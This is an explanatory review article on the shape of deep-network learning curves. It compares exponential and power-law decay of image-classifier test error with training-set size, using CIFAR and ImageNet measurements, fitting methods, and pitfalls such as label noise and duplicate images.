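# Does Deep-Network Test Error Fall Exponentially with Training-Set Size? Learning-Curve Shape and Data Forecasts

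## Test error, learning curves and the two candidate shapes

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current ones are deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, an engineer gathers images that people have labelled and runs an optimisation procedure, usually a variant of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with the labels. Accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to accuracy on other images, because a large network can memorise the ones it was trained on. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained a plain network with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It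 matched more than 97% of the training labels but mislabelled 45% of new images.

That 45% is a test error. Test error, E, is the probability that a trained classifier mislabels a random new example from the same source as its training data (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). Researchers estimate it by counting mistakes on a test set kept out of training. With 10,000 test images and a true error of 10%, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.3 percentage points. At a true error of 0.1%, the estimate rests on about ten misclassified images, and chance typically moves it by about a third of its value. This makes the two candidate shapes harder to tell apart, because they differ most where the error is tiny.

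Error also differs from loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, penalizes confident wrong answers heavily, so it can rise while the number of mistakes falls. When Zhouluo doubled the training set of an 18-layer network from 10,000 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error dropped from 26.2% to 20.5%, but test loss rose slightly, from 1.37 to 1.41.

Three public datasets recur in the evidence. Two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each hold 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100, grouped into 20 official super-classes of five, such as aquatic mammals. The third, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs. Its organisers list 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) note in *Pervasive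 Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that most researchers report error on the validation images because the test labels are private.

### How researchers make a learning curve

A learning curve shows E as a function of n, the number of training examples, with a newly trained network at each n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of several decades of work, give the exact version. Draw a training set of size n at random, train on it, measure the error, and average over all the training sets that chance could have produced:

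E(n) = average, over random training sets S of size n, of the test error after training on S.

The average matters because a small subset may be unusually easy or bad, and a curve through single runs mixes that luck with the effect of n.

Real experiments can only approximate this. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020), Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues leave the benchmark's test set alone and reserve a fifth of the training data for testing. For a point at a quarter of the available images, they train four networks on four separate quarters. They also use validation data to choose a new learning-rate schedule at each n, since a schedule that suits 50,000 images may work badly for 5,000. They model the variance between runs as the sum of a constant part from random initialisation and a part from the choice of subset that shrinks as 1/n.

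The shape of a learning curve can also depend on whether the experimenter uses the same network at every training-set size or chooses a new one each time. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu shuffled each dataset, cut subsets that roughly doubled in size, and scored every model on one fixed held-out set. For each subset, they searched again for the network size that worked best. In their machine-translation tests, a network of fixed size ran out of capacity and its curve levelled off, while the curve through the best network at each training-set size kept falling over a longer range.

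### Other curves that look similar

Many plots of falling error have something other than n on the horizontal axis, and people often call those learning curves too. The commonest is error or loss against training time, with the training set fixed. Viering and Loog reserve the name "training curve" for it. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, argues that words like "exponential" and "power-law" mean nothing until somebody names the axis, and his own survey contains a good example. If the loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped (strongly convex) function of the weights, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining excess loss by at most a constant below one, so the loss falls exponentially in the number of steps. Yet against n, Novikov reports, a power law with a floor fits the great majority of learning problems. One training project could show both at once.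 (The loss of a deep network is not bowl-shaped, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.)

Test error can also be plotted against model size. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) summarises earlier measurements in which error falls roughly as a power law in the amount of data and in the width or depth of the network. In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) instead vary the number of classes. They find that error on tasks built from CIFAR-100 grows as a power of this number when the classes are meaningful groups.

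Date is the most misleading horizontal axis for a plot of test error. The blogger srconstantin collected published results on several image benchmarks and plotted minus the logarithm of the error against time. Some of the lines were straight, including ImageNet's, which means error fell exponentially over time. But ImageNet's training set has stayed the same since 2012. Better architectures, more computation and sometimes outside data produced that decline, so it doesn't show how error depends on n.

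### Exponential decay and the power law

Exponential decay means that error halves each time a fixed number of examples, the halving distance h, joins the training set:

E = A·2^(−n/h).

A power law means that error falls by a fixed factor each time n grows by a fixed factor:

E = A·n^(−b).

The exponent b sets the steepness. Halving the error takes four times as much data when b = 0.5 and about ten times as much when b = 0.3. The constant A sets the height of the curve and takes different values in the two formulas.

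Real learning curves usually level off above zero. The error floor, F, is the error that remains however much data the engineer adds. Adding it to the two formulas gives E = F + A·2^(−n/h) and E = F + A·n^(−b). The table shows a made-up classifier with h = 2,000 and b = 0.5, and with constants chosen so that the two shapes agree at 1,000 and 2,000 images.

| n | Exponential, no floor | Power law, no floor | Exponential, F = 5% | Power law, F = 5% |
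|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2,000 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4,000 | 14.1% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 25.0% |
| 8,000 | 3.5% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 19.1% |
| 16,000 | 0.2% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 15.0% |
| 32,000 | 0.0009% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 12.1% |

After five doublings, two curves that started out together differ by a factor of about 8,000. In the formulas without a floor, each extra example removes the fraction (ln 2)/h of the remaining error under exponential decay, whatever the value of n. Under a power law it removes the fraction b/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. For the classifier in the table, 100 more images always remove about 3.4% of the remaining error if the curve is exponential. If it is a power law, they remove 4.7% at n = 1,000 and less than 0.2% at n = 32,000. Each halving of the error therefore takes a fixed number of extra images on an exponential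 curve, while on a power law it requires multiplying the whole dataset by a fixed factor.

Neither formula can hold from the first image. The power law in the table would give an error of about 1,265% at n = 1, and the exponential would give 57% with no data, where guessing among ten equally common classes gives 90%. Hestness and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than roughly 25 ImageNet images per class did little better than guessing. They sketch a typical curve as a flat stretch near the error rate of guessing, then a power law, then another flat stretch at the error floor.

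### Where the floor comes from

Part of the error floor comes from the task itself. If the same picture could fairly carry either of two labels, no classifier can be right every time. The lowest error any classifier could reach is called the Bayes error. Wrong labels in the test set raise the floor further. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and asked five people to check each one. The checkers rejected the given label for 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test images, 5.85% of CIFAR-100's and 5.83% of ImageNet's validation images. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes another labeling problem, pictures that show several of the listed classes but carry one label, such as a CIFAR-100 "forest" with a man and a boy in it.

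We can't read F straight off those percentages, because a network can score below the share of bad labels. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger networks reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones do, presumably because the mislabelling is systematic enough to learn. Estimates of the Bayes error can be unreliable too. Ushio and colleagues show one for CIFAR-10 that was higher than the error of an existing network, which is impossible if both numbers are for the same task. They trace the discrepancy to annotators who had labelled the shrunken images, a harder job than the original labelling.

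Estimating the floor F from the curve is not much safer. Hoiem and colleagues fitted CIFAR-100 errors very well with a power law plus a floor. But when they refitted a curve for another dataset 100 times, randomly redrawing its four data points each time, the estimated floor varied widely, although the estimated error at the largest n barely changed. This uncertainty makes the two shapes harder to tell apart, because an exponential approaching its floor flattens out much as a power law does.

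### Two measured curves

Zhouluo trained the 18-layer network, a ResNet-18 (a common design in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers), at five sizes of training set. Subtracting his accuracies from 100% gives these test errors:

| n | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36.0% | 71.9% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| 20,000 | 20.5% | 54.0% |
| 30,000 | 17.6% | 45.6% |
| 50,000 | 14.4% | 40.0% |

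On CIFAR-10, an exponential without a floor through the first two points would reach about 2% error at 50,000 images. A power law through the same points would reach about 12%, much nearer the measured 14.4%. The shape is less clear on CIFAR-100, where the error fell by 15 to 18% for every 10,000 images added between 5,000 and 30,000. That is close to exponential decay, with the error halving about every 38,000 images. At that rate the error would have been about 32% at 50,000 images, but it was 40%, a slowdown that measurements ending at 30,000 would have missed.

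These curves are rough because Zhouluo used only one random seed and one subset at each size, and none of the usual techniques for getting more out of small datasets. It also reported each network's lowest test error across epochs (passes over the training data), which makes the errors look slightly too low. If a curve starts near chance, a stretch that looks exponential could also just be the bend where the network begins to learn.

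The question is which of the two shapes the test error of deep networks follows on real images, and over what range of n, since a curve may look like one shape while n grows sixfold and like the other beyond that. Viering and Loog judged in 2021 that power laws were only a good candidate for deep networks, because most studies that reported them had not tried any other formula on the same data. Researchers usually try to separate the shapes by looking for straight lines on logarithmic plots. The answer matters to a forecaster, someone who has trained on a small dataset and must say how much more data to buy. For the made-up classifier without a floor, whose measured errors were 40% and 28.3%, the exponential predicts that reaching 5% takes 7,000 labelled images in total, and the power law predicts 64,000.

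## Testing for exponential decay with log-error plots

Logarithms turn each of the two shapes into a straight line, but on different plots. Taking logarithms of E = A·2^(−n/h) gives

ln E = ln A − (ln 2/h)·n,

which is a straight line on a semi-log plot, with ln E on the vertical axis and n on an ordinary scale along the bottom. The same step on E = A·n^(−b) gives

ln E = ln A − b·ln n,

a straight line on a log-log plot, where the horizontal axis is logarithmic too. On the wrong plot each shape bends. A power law on a semi-log plot starts steep and flattens out, while exponential decay on a log-log plot falls more and more steeply.

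### The test step by step

The test starts from a learning curve averaged over several runs at each size. Doubling the training-set size from one point to the next works well, because equal steps put about half the points into the last doubling. The averaged error should fall steadily, since neither formula allows a rise. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves on tabular data, that about 14% of the curves either rose significantly somewhere or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns, and a straight-line test on such a curve means little. The share was 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network.

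The next step is to fit a straight line to each of the two plots. The fit is usually scored by r², the share of the variation in the plotted values that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Kadie (1995) explained in *Seer*, a thesis on predicting how many examples a learning program needs, why ordinary least squares is a poor way to fit the lines. A classifier that gets every test example right has an error of zero, which has no logarithm. Least squares also treats all points as equally noisy, but counts of mistakes follow the binomial distribution, so the noise changes with the error and, on a logarithmic scale, is greatest where the error is lowest. Weighting each point by its reliability helps. When Hoiem and colleagues did this for 16 CIFAR-100 classifiers, their average prediction error at training-set sizes left out of the fit fell from 1.21 to 1.04 percentage points.

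The last and most informative step is to fit each formula without one of the training-set sizes, usually the largest, and compare its predicted error at that size with the measured error. A high R² does not ensure accurate predictions. The power law with a floor that Hoiem and colleagues fitted had an R² of 0.998. A more flexible formula with an extra term had an R² of 0.999 but predicted the left-out sizes worse, missing by 1.30 points on average. The check is independent only if the fit excludes the point being predicted. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a study of classifiers for motion-sensor signals, used its full training pool as the tenth point of every fit, and acknowledges that this point cannot serve as an independent check.

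### A worked example

Suppose the true curve is a noise-free power law without a floor, E(n) = 0.5·(n/500)^(−0.4). It gives errors of 21.8%, 16.5% and 12.5% at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 images. These points lie exactly on a straight line on a log-log plot. On a semi-log plot of log error against n they curve, but the best straight line still has an r² of 0.96, so a high r² on this plot can come from a power law.

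An exponential through the last two points falls from 16.5% to 12.5% error over 8,000 images, so it halves every 20,000 images. The same curve gives 18.9% at 4,000 images, nearly three points below the actual 21.8%.

A test set of 10,000 images is large enough to show the difference. With that many images, an error of 21.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 points. The exponential's prediction is also uncertain because it comes from two noisy measurements. With both uncertainties included, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. With 1,000 test images, it would be barely one standard error.

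The comparison is harder if the exponential can level off above zero error. The table also includes an exponential that passes through the same three points and levels off at 11.1%, with the distance to that level halving about every 4,050 training images.

| n | Power law, b = 0.4 | Exponential, no floor | Exponential, F = 11.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 28.7% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| 4,000 | 21.8% | 18.9% | 21.8% |
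| 8,000 | 16.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 16,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 32,000 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 64,000 | 7.2% | 2.4% | 11.1% |

The three middle rows cannot distinguish between the formulas in the first and last columns, because both match those rows exactly. The formulas imply very different things about the value of more data. Each has three constants, so testing it requires measurements at four or more training-set sizes. Another measurement at 2,000 or 32,000 images would help.

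### Cohn and Tesauro's four functions

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro ran this kind of test on networks small enough to train thousands of times. The alternative to exponential decay was a 1/n curve, which came from learning theory. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, D, is the largest number of inputs a network can label in every possible way as its weights change. Theorems guarantee that if a network fits all n of its training examples, its error will very probably be no higher than roughly D/n. It was not known whether the average error followed 1/n or fell faster, though Tesauro had already seen exponential decay in an earlier experiment.

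They chose four functions that a network can represent exactly and used no mislabelled examples, so the error floor was zero. Two of the functions have XOR in their names, which means that the answer depends on whether two values differ.

| Function | Inputs | Correct answer is 1 when | r², ln E against n | r², 1/E against n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 binary | more than half the inputs are 1 | 0.982 | under 0.97 |
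| Real-valued threshold | 50 numbers from 0 to 1 | the inputs add up to more than 25 | 0.943 | 0.996 |
| Majority-XOR | 26 binary | the last input disagrees with the majority of the other 25 | 0.994 | 0.940 |
| Threshold-XOR | 25 numbers from 0 to 1, one binary | the last input disagrees with the threshold function of the other 25 | 0.959 | 0.997 |

For majority and the real-valued threshold, they used networks without hidden units and training sets of 40 to 500 examples in steps of 20, with twenty networks at each size. For the XOR functions, which needed three hidden units, the training sets ran from 40 to 1,000 examples, with forty networks at each size. Every run had new training examples, test examples and initial weights. They estimated each network's error on 2,048 test examples and averaged over the runs.

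They compared the shapes by plotting ln E against n, which gives a straight line under exponential decay, and 1/E against n, which gives a straight line if E = B/(n + a) for some constants a and B. Exponential decay fit better with binary inputs, and 1/n decay fit better with real-valued inputs. This pattern held whether or not the function needed hidden units.

The r² values in the two columns come from different vertical scales, so a small difference between them is hard to interpret. Cohn and Tesauro therefore added a check with artificial data. They added random noise as large as their error bars to the best-fitting curve, refitted the line and recorded r², repeating this many times to find what r² to expect if the formula were true. For majority, the real r² was higher than in 40% of the artificial datasets under the exponential but only 6% under the 1/n law. For the real-valued threshold,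 the figures were 14% under the exponential and 40% under 1/n. The majority-XOR check was inconclusive, since the figures were 40% for the exponential and 60% for 1/n, and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than a pure exponential.

These experiments are good evidence that test error in small networks can fall exponentially with training-set size. Cohn and Tesauro varied the learning rate, initial weight size and other settings, and the shape of the curve did not change. In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1992), they again reported exponential cases, but found no evidence for the "gap" proposed in statistical theories to explain them.

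Some of their choices weaken the comparison. The only power law they tested was 1/n, because theory predicted it and they considered a free exponent less reliable, so they didn't rule out a steeper one such as 1/n². For the XOR functions, they analysed only sizes of 200 and above, after seeing the curve change shape there. They also discarded runs that failed to fit the training set in time, including 258 of the 1,960 majority-XOR runs. If these failures were more common on some kinds of training set than others, the averages are slightly off.

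### What other comparisons found

Viering and Loog count Cohn and Tesauro's work among three studies with fairly strong evidence against the power law. A second study fitted formulas to the learning curves of decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier, on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted well on 86 of them. An exponential with a floor had the lowest error on 64 datasets and a power law with a floor on 13, but the study scored each formula on the same points used to fit it. The third study favored a logarithm, E = c − a·ln n, but it used only four datasets and did not try a power law with a floor. A logarithm eventually gives a negative error as n grows, so it can at best describe a limited range of training-set sizes.

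Most of the other comparisons in their review favoured power laws. In one study of decision trees, a power law without a floor fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets. Another study, which added logistic regression, found that a power law with a floor extrapolated best. The largest study they cite found that power laws often fitted well, but that other formulas with four constants did about as well, and two of these did better on larger datasets when there were enough points. Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula describes all learning curves.

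Many studies fit one formula without comparing it with others. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits a power law with a floor to seven points per curve. *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicts people's fear ratings from pictures, fits exponential decay with a floor to seven dataset sizes, and *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* fits a logarithm. All 1,648 fits in the tabular study converged, but this shows only that the software found the best constants for the chosen formula, and it probably would have done the same for a different one.

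### Bounds and the local decay rate

An upper bound on the error can have a different shape from a curve fitted to measured errors, because it only limits how large the error can be. All of Cohn and Tesauro's measured curves lay below the theoretical 1/n bounds, and the exponential ones lay increasingly far below as n grew. According to Viering and Loog, such bounds can be loose because they cover the worst possible data distribution, which may differ at each n, while a real learning curve uses the same distribution throughout.

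An exponential upper bound that covers only a finite range of n is an equally weak guide to the curve's shape. The power law from the worked example stays below 2^(−n/17,000) at every size from 500 to 64,000 images, so someone who stopped at 64,000 could truthfully report an exponential bound. At 128,000 images the bound falls to 0.5%, but the error is still 5.4%. Any error curve satisfies an exponential bound up to any chosen size if the constant in front of the exponential is large enough. Only a bound with fixed constants that holds for every n rules out a power law.

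The more useful quantity is the local decay rate, the drop in ln E per added image between two neighbouring sizes:

local decay rate = −Δln E/Δn.

The local slope on the log-error plot, −Δln E/Δn, is roughly the fraction of the remaining error that each extra image removes. It is constant under exponential decay without a floor, and it halves with every doubling of n under a power law. In the worked example, it falls from 0.069 per 1,000 images between 4,000 and 8,000 images to 0.035 between 8,000 and 16,000. With a 10,000-image test set, the standard errors are about 0.007 and 0.004, so the drop is visible. Under a power law, the local slope on the log-log plot, −Δln E/Δln n, stays at b.

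Applying both to Zhouluo's measurements of a ResNet-18 gives this:

| Interval of n | CIFAR-10, decay rate per 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, log-log slope | CIFAR-100, decay rate per 1,000 images | CIFAR-100, log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.064 | 0.46 | 0.019 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.019 | 0.28 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.38 | 0.017 | 0.42 |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.39 | 0.007 | 0.26 |

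On CIFAR-10, the decay rate fell to about a sixth of its starting value while the log-log slope stayed between 0.35 and 0.46, as expected under a power law. On CIFAR-100, the decay rate fell by more than half after 30,000 images. That drop is far larger than the test set's sampling error, but random variation between training runs could account for part of it. Knowing the curve's shape would not identify its cause, because, as Novikov argues, three different mechanisms produce curves that look the same.

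### What can mislead

Power-law and exponential decay are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of training-set sizes. Suppose the experimenter in the worked example had measured only between 8,000 and 16,000 images. At 12,000 images, the power law gives 14.0% error and the exponential through the two endpoints gives 14.4%. The difference is about one standard error for a 10,000-image test set. Measuring more sizes within this range would help much less than measuring one size outside it.

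Hyperparameters tuned on 50,000 images are likely to make the error at 5,000 too high, and those tuned on 5,000 tend to raise the error at 50,000. On a semi-log plot, an error that is too high at either end adds an upward bend, so exponential decay can look like a power law. An error that is too high in the middle adds a downward bend, so a power law can look exponential. Viering and Loog recommend retuning for every training set, though that takes a lot of computation.

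Plotting loss in place of error can give a different slope, because the two can fall at different speeds in the same runs. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) fitted log-log lines between 900 and 9,000 images and found exponents of 0.62 for error and 0.58 for cross-entropy loss. That difference is small, but the two can differ much more because cross-entropy has no upper limit and error cannot exceed 100%.

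A log-error plot can mislead when the test error E has a floor F, either because F is left in or because the wrong value is subtracted. If F is left in, the local decay rate of an exponential becomes (ln 2/h)·(1 − F/E). This rate shrinks as the error nears the floor and has halved by the time the error is twice the floor, even though the part above the floor is still decaying exponentially. Subtracting F before taking logarithms fixes this if F is right, but if F is too large, a power law can look exponential. For example, subtracting a floor of 11.1% from the three errors in the worked example leaves 10.6%, 5.4% and 1.4%, which lie on a straight line on a semi-log plot. Because the estimated floor is so unstable, an experimenter should show the plot for several plausible values of F.

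Wrong test labels can create an error floor, but its size is uncertain. The rates that Northcutt and colleagues found, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.85% for CIFAR-100, are lower limits because people checked only the flagged images. The rates also include labels that may not be mistakes. Of the 54 rejected CIFAR-10 labels, a majority of checkers agreed on the algorithm's replacement for 18 and reached no majority for 32. If the full rate became an error floor, it would cut the local decay rate of an exponential on CIFAR-10 by about 11% at an error of 5% and by half at about 1.1%. Bad labels would distort a CIFAR-100 curve much earlier, cutting the decay rate by about 15% at an error of 40% and by half at 11.7%.

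Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, double the earlier estimate. But the measured accuracy of ordinary supervised networks rose by at most 1.2% with the new labels, so subtracting 12% from every ImageNet error would be a serious mistake.

Some CIFAR test images have near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same photograph shifted or recoloured. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network to find the nearest training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found training-set copies of 286 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. Including copies within the test set, the shares are 3.25% and 10%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers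 Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, examined the ten nearest neighbours of each test image under two measures of similarity and found that about 800 CIFAR-10 test images, or 8%, had near-duplicates in the training set.

A 110-layer ResNet misclassified 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with a copy in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced these duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. Some of this increase may be because the new images were harder than the rest of the test set. The 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.51 points, which would mean it misclassified about 16% of the replacements, three times its usual rate.

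Duplicates also affect the shape of a learning curve, because a random subset of the training set contains only some of the copies, about half of them if it has half of the images. As a rough model, suppose a network always classifies a test image correctly when it has seen the copy, and otherwise is as likely to misclassify it as any other test image. On CIFAR-100 the copies would then add about 0.002 per 1,000 images to the local decay rate at every n. Exponential decay would also produce a constant rate, and the copies' contribution is about a quarter of the rate in the last row of the CIFAR-100 measurements above. Barz and Denzler's ciFAIR test sets remove this effect.

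### An exponential fit on CIFAR-10

Berman, Heckman and Klinger (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Inference and Learning*, report an exponential learning curve on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers, starting with 500 images and adding 500 at a time, and did this ten times with different initial weights. In the run they show, an exponential with a floor fitted the curve with an R² of 0.96, against 0.92 for a power law, and they report that the other runs generally favoured the exponential too. On two simpler image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), they fitted power laws, with R² between 0.96 and 0.99.

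But their vertical axis is cross-entropy loss. The fitted curve is

loss = 4.1·e^(−0.000113n) + 0.60,

so the part above the floor halves about every 6,100 images. At 500 images it gives a loss of about 4.5. A network that ignored the picture and gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, and the fitted curve stays above that until about 7,800 images. The trained network almost certainly labels more than a tenth of the pictures correctly at those sizes, so the high loss must come from confident wrong answers. Much of the drop that the exponential describes is probably overconfidence fading as the training set grows, which can happen with little change in the number of mistakes.

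The training recipe may have made the overconfidence worse. Berman and colleagues gave smaller datasets more epochs to keep the total amount of training equal, using four epochs at 60,000 images and therefore 480 at 500 images. They did not tune the settings or set any sizes aside to check the two formulas' predictions. Plotting test error from the same runs both ways would be a fairer test. Without it, their result is weak evidence about E, and the CIFAR-10 errors of Zhouluo's larger network suggest a power law.

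## Measured error curves on image classification

Several groups have trained classifiers on growing subsets of an image dataset and recorded the test error at each size. None of the main studies fitted an exponential to those errors, so comparing an exponential with another curve shape requires working from the published numbers.

### ImageNet from 1 to 800 images per class

Hestness and colleagues produced an early large-scale error curve in 2017. They drew subsets of 1 to 800 images per class from ImageNet, or 1,000 to 800,000 images in all, and trained ResNets on each. The networks had 10 to 200 layers and 89,000 to 121 million weights. The researchers turned off weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, because it might have limited what each network could fit. The best network size grew roughly as n^0.57, where n is the number of training images, so when the training set was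 ten times larger, the best network was nearly four times larger.

Once the networks did better than guessing, at roughly 25 images per class, error fell as a power law, and it had not reached a floor by 800 images per class. The exponent was 0.309 for top-1 error (ordinary test error), 0.35 for cross-entropy loss, and 0.488 for top-5 error. Top-5 error counts a mistake only when the correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses. The networks and images were the same in all three cases, so the exponent depends on the error metric as well as the dataset.

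The power-law stretch covers five doublings of n. With b = 0.309, each doubling cuts top-1 error by about 19%, and all five cut it to about a third of its starting value. An exponential without a floor that matched the first doubling would have cut the error to about a thousandth of its starting value by 800 images per class, so we can reject it without a formal fit. An exponential with a high floor is more plausible, but it would have flattened on the log-log plot before the end of the range.

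Hestness and colleagues treat a departure from the power law as a sign of poor tuning, which favours straight log-log lines. When their language models departed from the line on large training sets, they searched harder for good settings, and the new settings usually closed much of the gap. Retuning is sensible because large networks are hard to train well, but retuning only the points that miss the expected line tends to confirm that line. They didn't fit an exponential to any of their curves.

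### Exponents across datasets and architectures

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the learning curve without changing its slope. They had tested only ResNets on images, so this conclusion rested on their language and speech experiments. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) tested 19 architectures, from plain fully connected networks to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two more sets of handwritten characters, EMNIST and KMNIST. They turned each dataset into a two-class task and trained every network with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, until it made no mistakes on its training images. They then fitted a straight line to log error against log n.

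The exponents clustered by dataset, and harder datasets generally had smaller ones. Differences between architectures on the same dataset were smaller but statistically significant, and the fully connected network was an outlier on MNIST and KMNIST. The CIFAR-10 curves fitted a power law least well. They departed from one when the networks processed 32 images per training step, but were cleaner with 256. Valle-Pérez and Louis warn that the exact value of an exponent can depend on how one measures it.

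They did not fit an exponential either, but another part of their work bears on the question. For each training set they estimated P, the probability that a network with random weights would label all n images correctly before any training. Leaving out small terms, they proved that

−ln(1 − E) < −ln P / n

holds with high probability for a network drawn at random from those that fit the training set. Adding one more image raises −ln P by an amount roughly proportional to the current error, so −ln P behaves like a running total of the errors at all smaller n. Under a power law with b below 1, that total grows as n^(1−b). Dividing by n gives n^(−b), so the bound falls with the same slope as the error.

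If error decayed exponentially, the running total would level off, so the bound would fall roughly as 1/n while the error dropped further and further below it. Instead, the measured errors and bounds had similar slopes on log-log plots for nearly every architecture and dataset. This supports the power law only indirectly, because the theorem assumes an idealised form of training and estimating P introduces its own errors.

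More recent measurements show a larger role for the architecture. In *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, a group of physicists in Rome trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The MNIST training sets ran from 89 to 48,000 images. For the ResNet and the transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they ran from 6,000 to 46,000 in steps of 5,000. The group repeated each training between 5 and 30 times with new subsets and new initial weights, kept the network sizes and learning rate fixed, and took the lowest test error reached during training. Power-law fits to those errors gave these exponents:

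| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| ResNet | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Each network has its steepest curve on MNIST and its shallowest on CIFAR-100, in line with Valle-Pérez and Louis. But on CIFAR-10 the ResNet's exponent is more than twice that of either other network. To halve its error, the ResNet needs about 3.4 times as much data and the transformer about 27 times as much.

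Zhouluo's CIFAR results also differ by architecture. Between 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average log-log slope is 0.10 for the plain network with three hidden layers, 0.28 for AlexNet (an early deep convolutional network) and 0.40 to 0.48 for the five ResNets. On CIFAR-100 the slopes are 0.06, 0.17 and 0.24 to 0.30. The plain network could fit nearly all of its training images, so a shortage of weights didn't cause it to level off. Slopes may have differed less among the 19 architectures that Valle-Pérez and Louis compared because most were convolutional and many were variants of ResNet or DenseNet. In their review *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) describe the exponent as depending jointly on the data and the algorithm, and the newer curves support this.

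Other training choices matter less. When the Rome group added weight decay on CIFAR-10, the ResNet's exponent stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 and the transformer's between 0.17 and 0.18. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent changed the small network's progress during training, but its final exponent was the same within error.

The group also predicted b by multiplying two other exponents. As a network trains, its weights grow, and the error falls as a power of one measure of their size. The size at which the error is lowest grows as a power of n. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the product of the two exponents is 0.53 × 1.01, or 0.54, against a directly fitted 0.56. The agreement is weaker evidence for the transformer on CIFAR-100, where the exponents are 0.0068 and 21 ± 6.

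Most of these measured exponents fall below the 0.5 that learning theory often predicts. Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?*, proved that for a certain class of deep networks no training method can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than 1/√n. In their experiments on regression and classification tasks, 1/√n fit the measured errors better than 1/n. The theorem does not rule out an exponential for image classifiers, because it concerns predicting numbers from noisy examples and describes the hardest function in the class. The experiments compared only two power laws.

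### Testing both shapes on the CIFAR curves

Berman and colleagues compared an exponential with a power law on image classifiers, but for loss rather than test error. On CIFAR-10, their average decay constant over ten runs implies that the loss above its floor halves with about every 4,300 additional training images. At that rate, less than 1% of it would remain at 30,000 images. Zhouluo's ResNet-18, a much larger network trained for longer, was still improving at that size in both test error and test loss. Berman and colleagues preferred power laws on the two easier datasets, with loss exponents of 0.74 and 1.01 on MNIST, depending on the network, and 1.32 on Fashion-MNIST.

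*SpiderNets*, the study of fear ratings, is the other image study with an exponential fit. It is little help here because its training sets held only 50 to 313 pictures and it measures error as the average gap between two ratings rather than the share of wrong labels.

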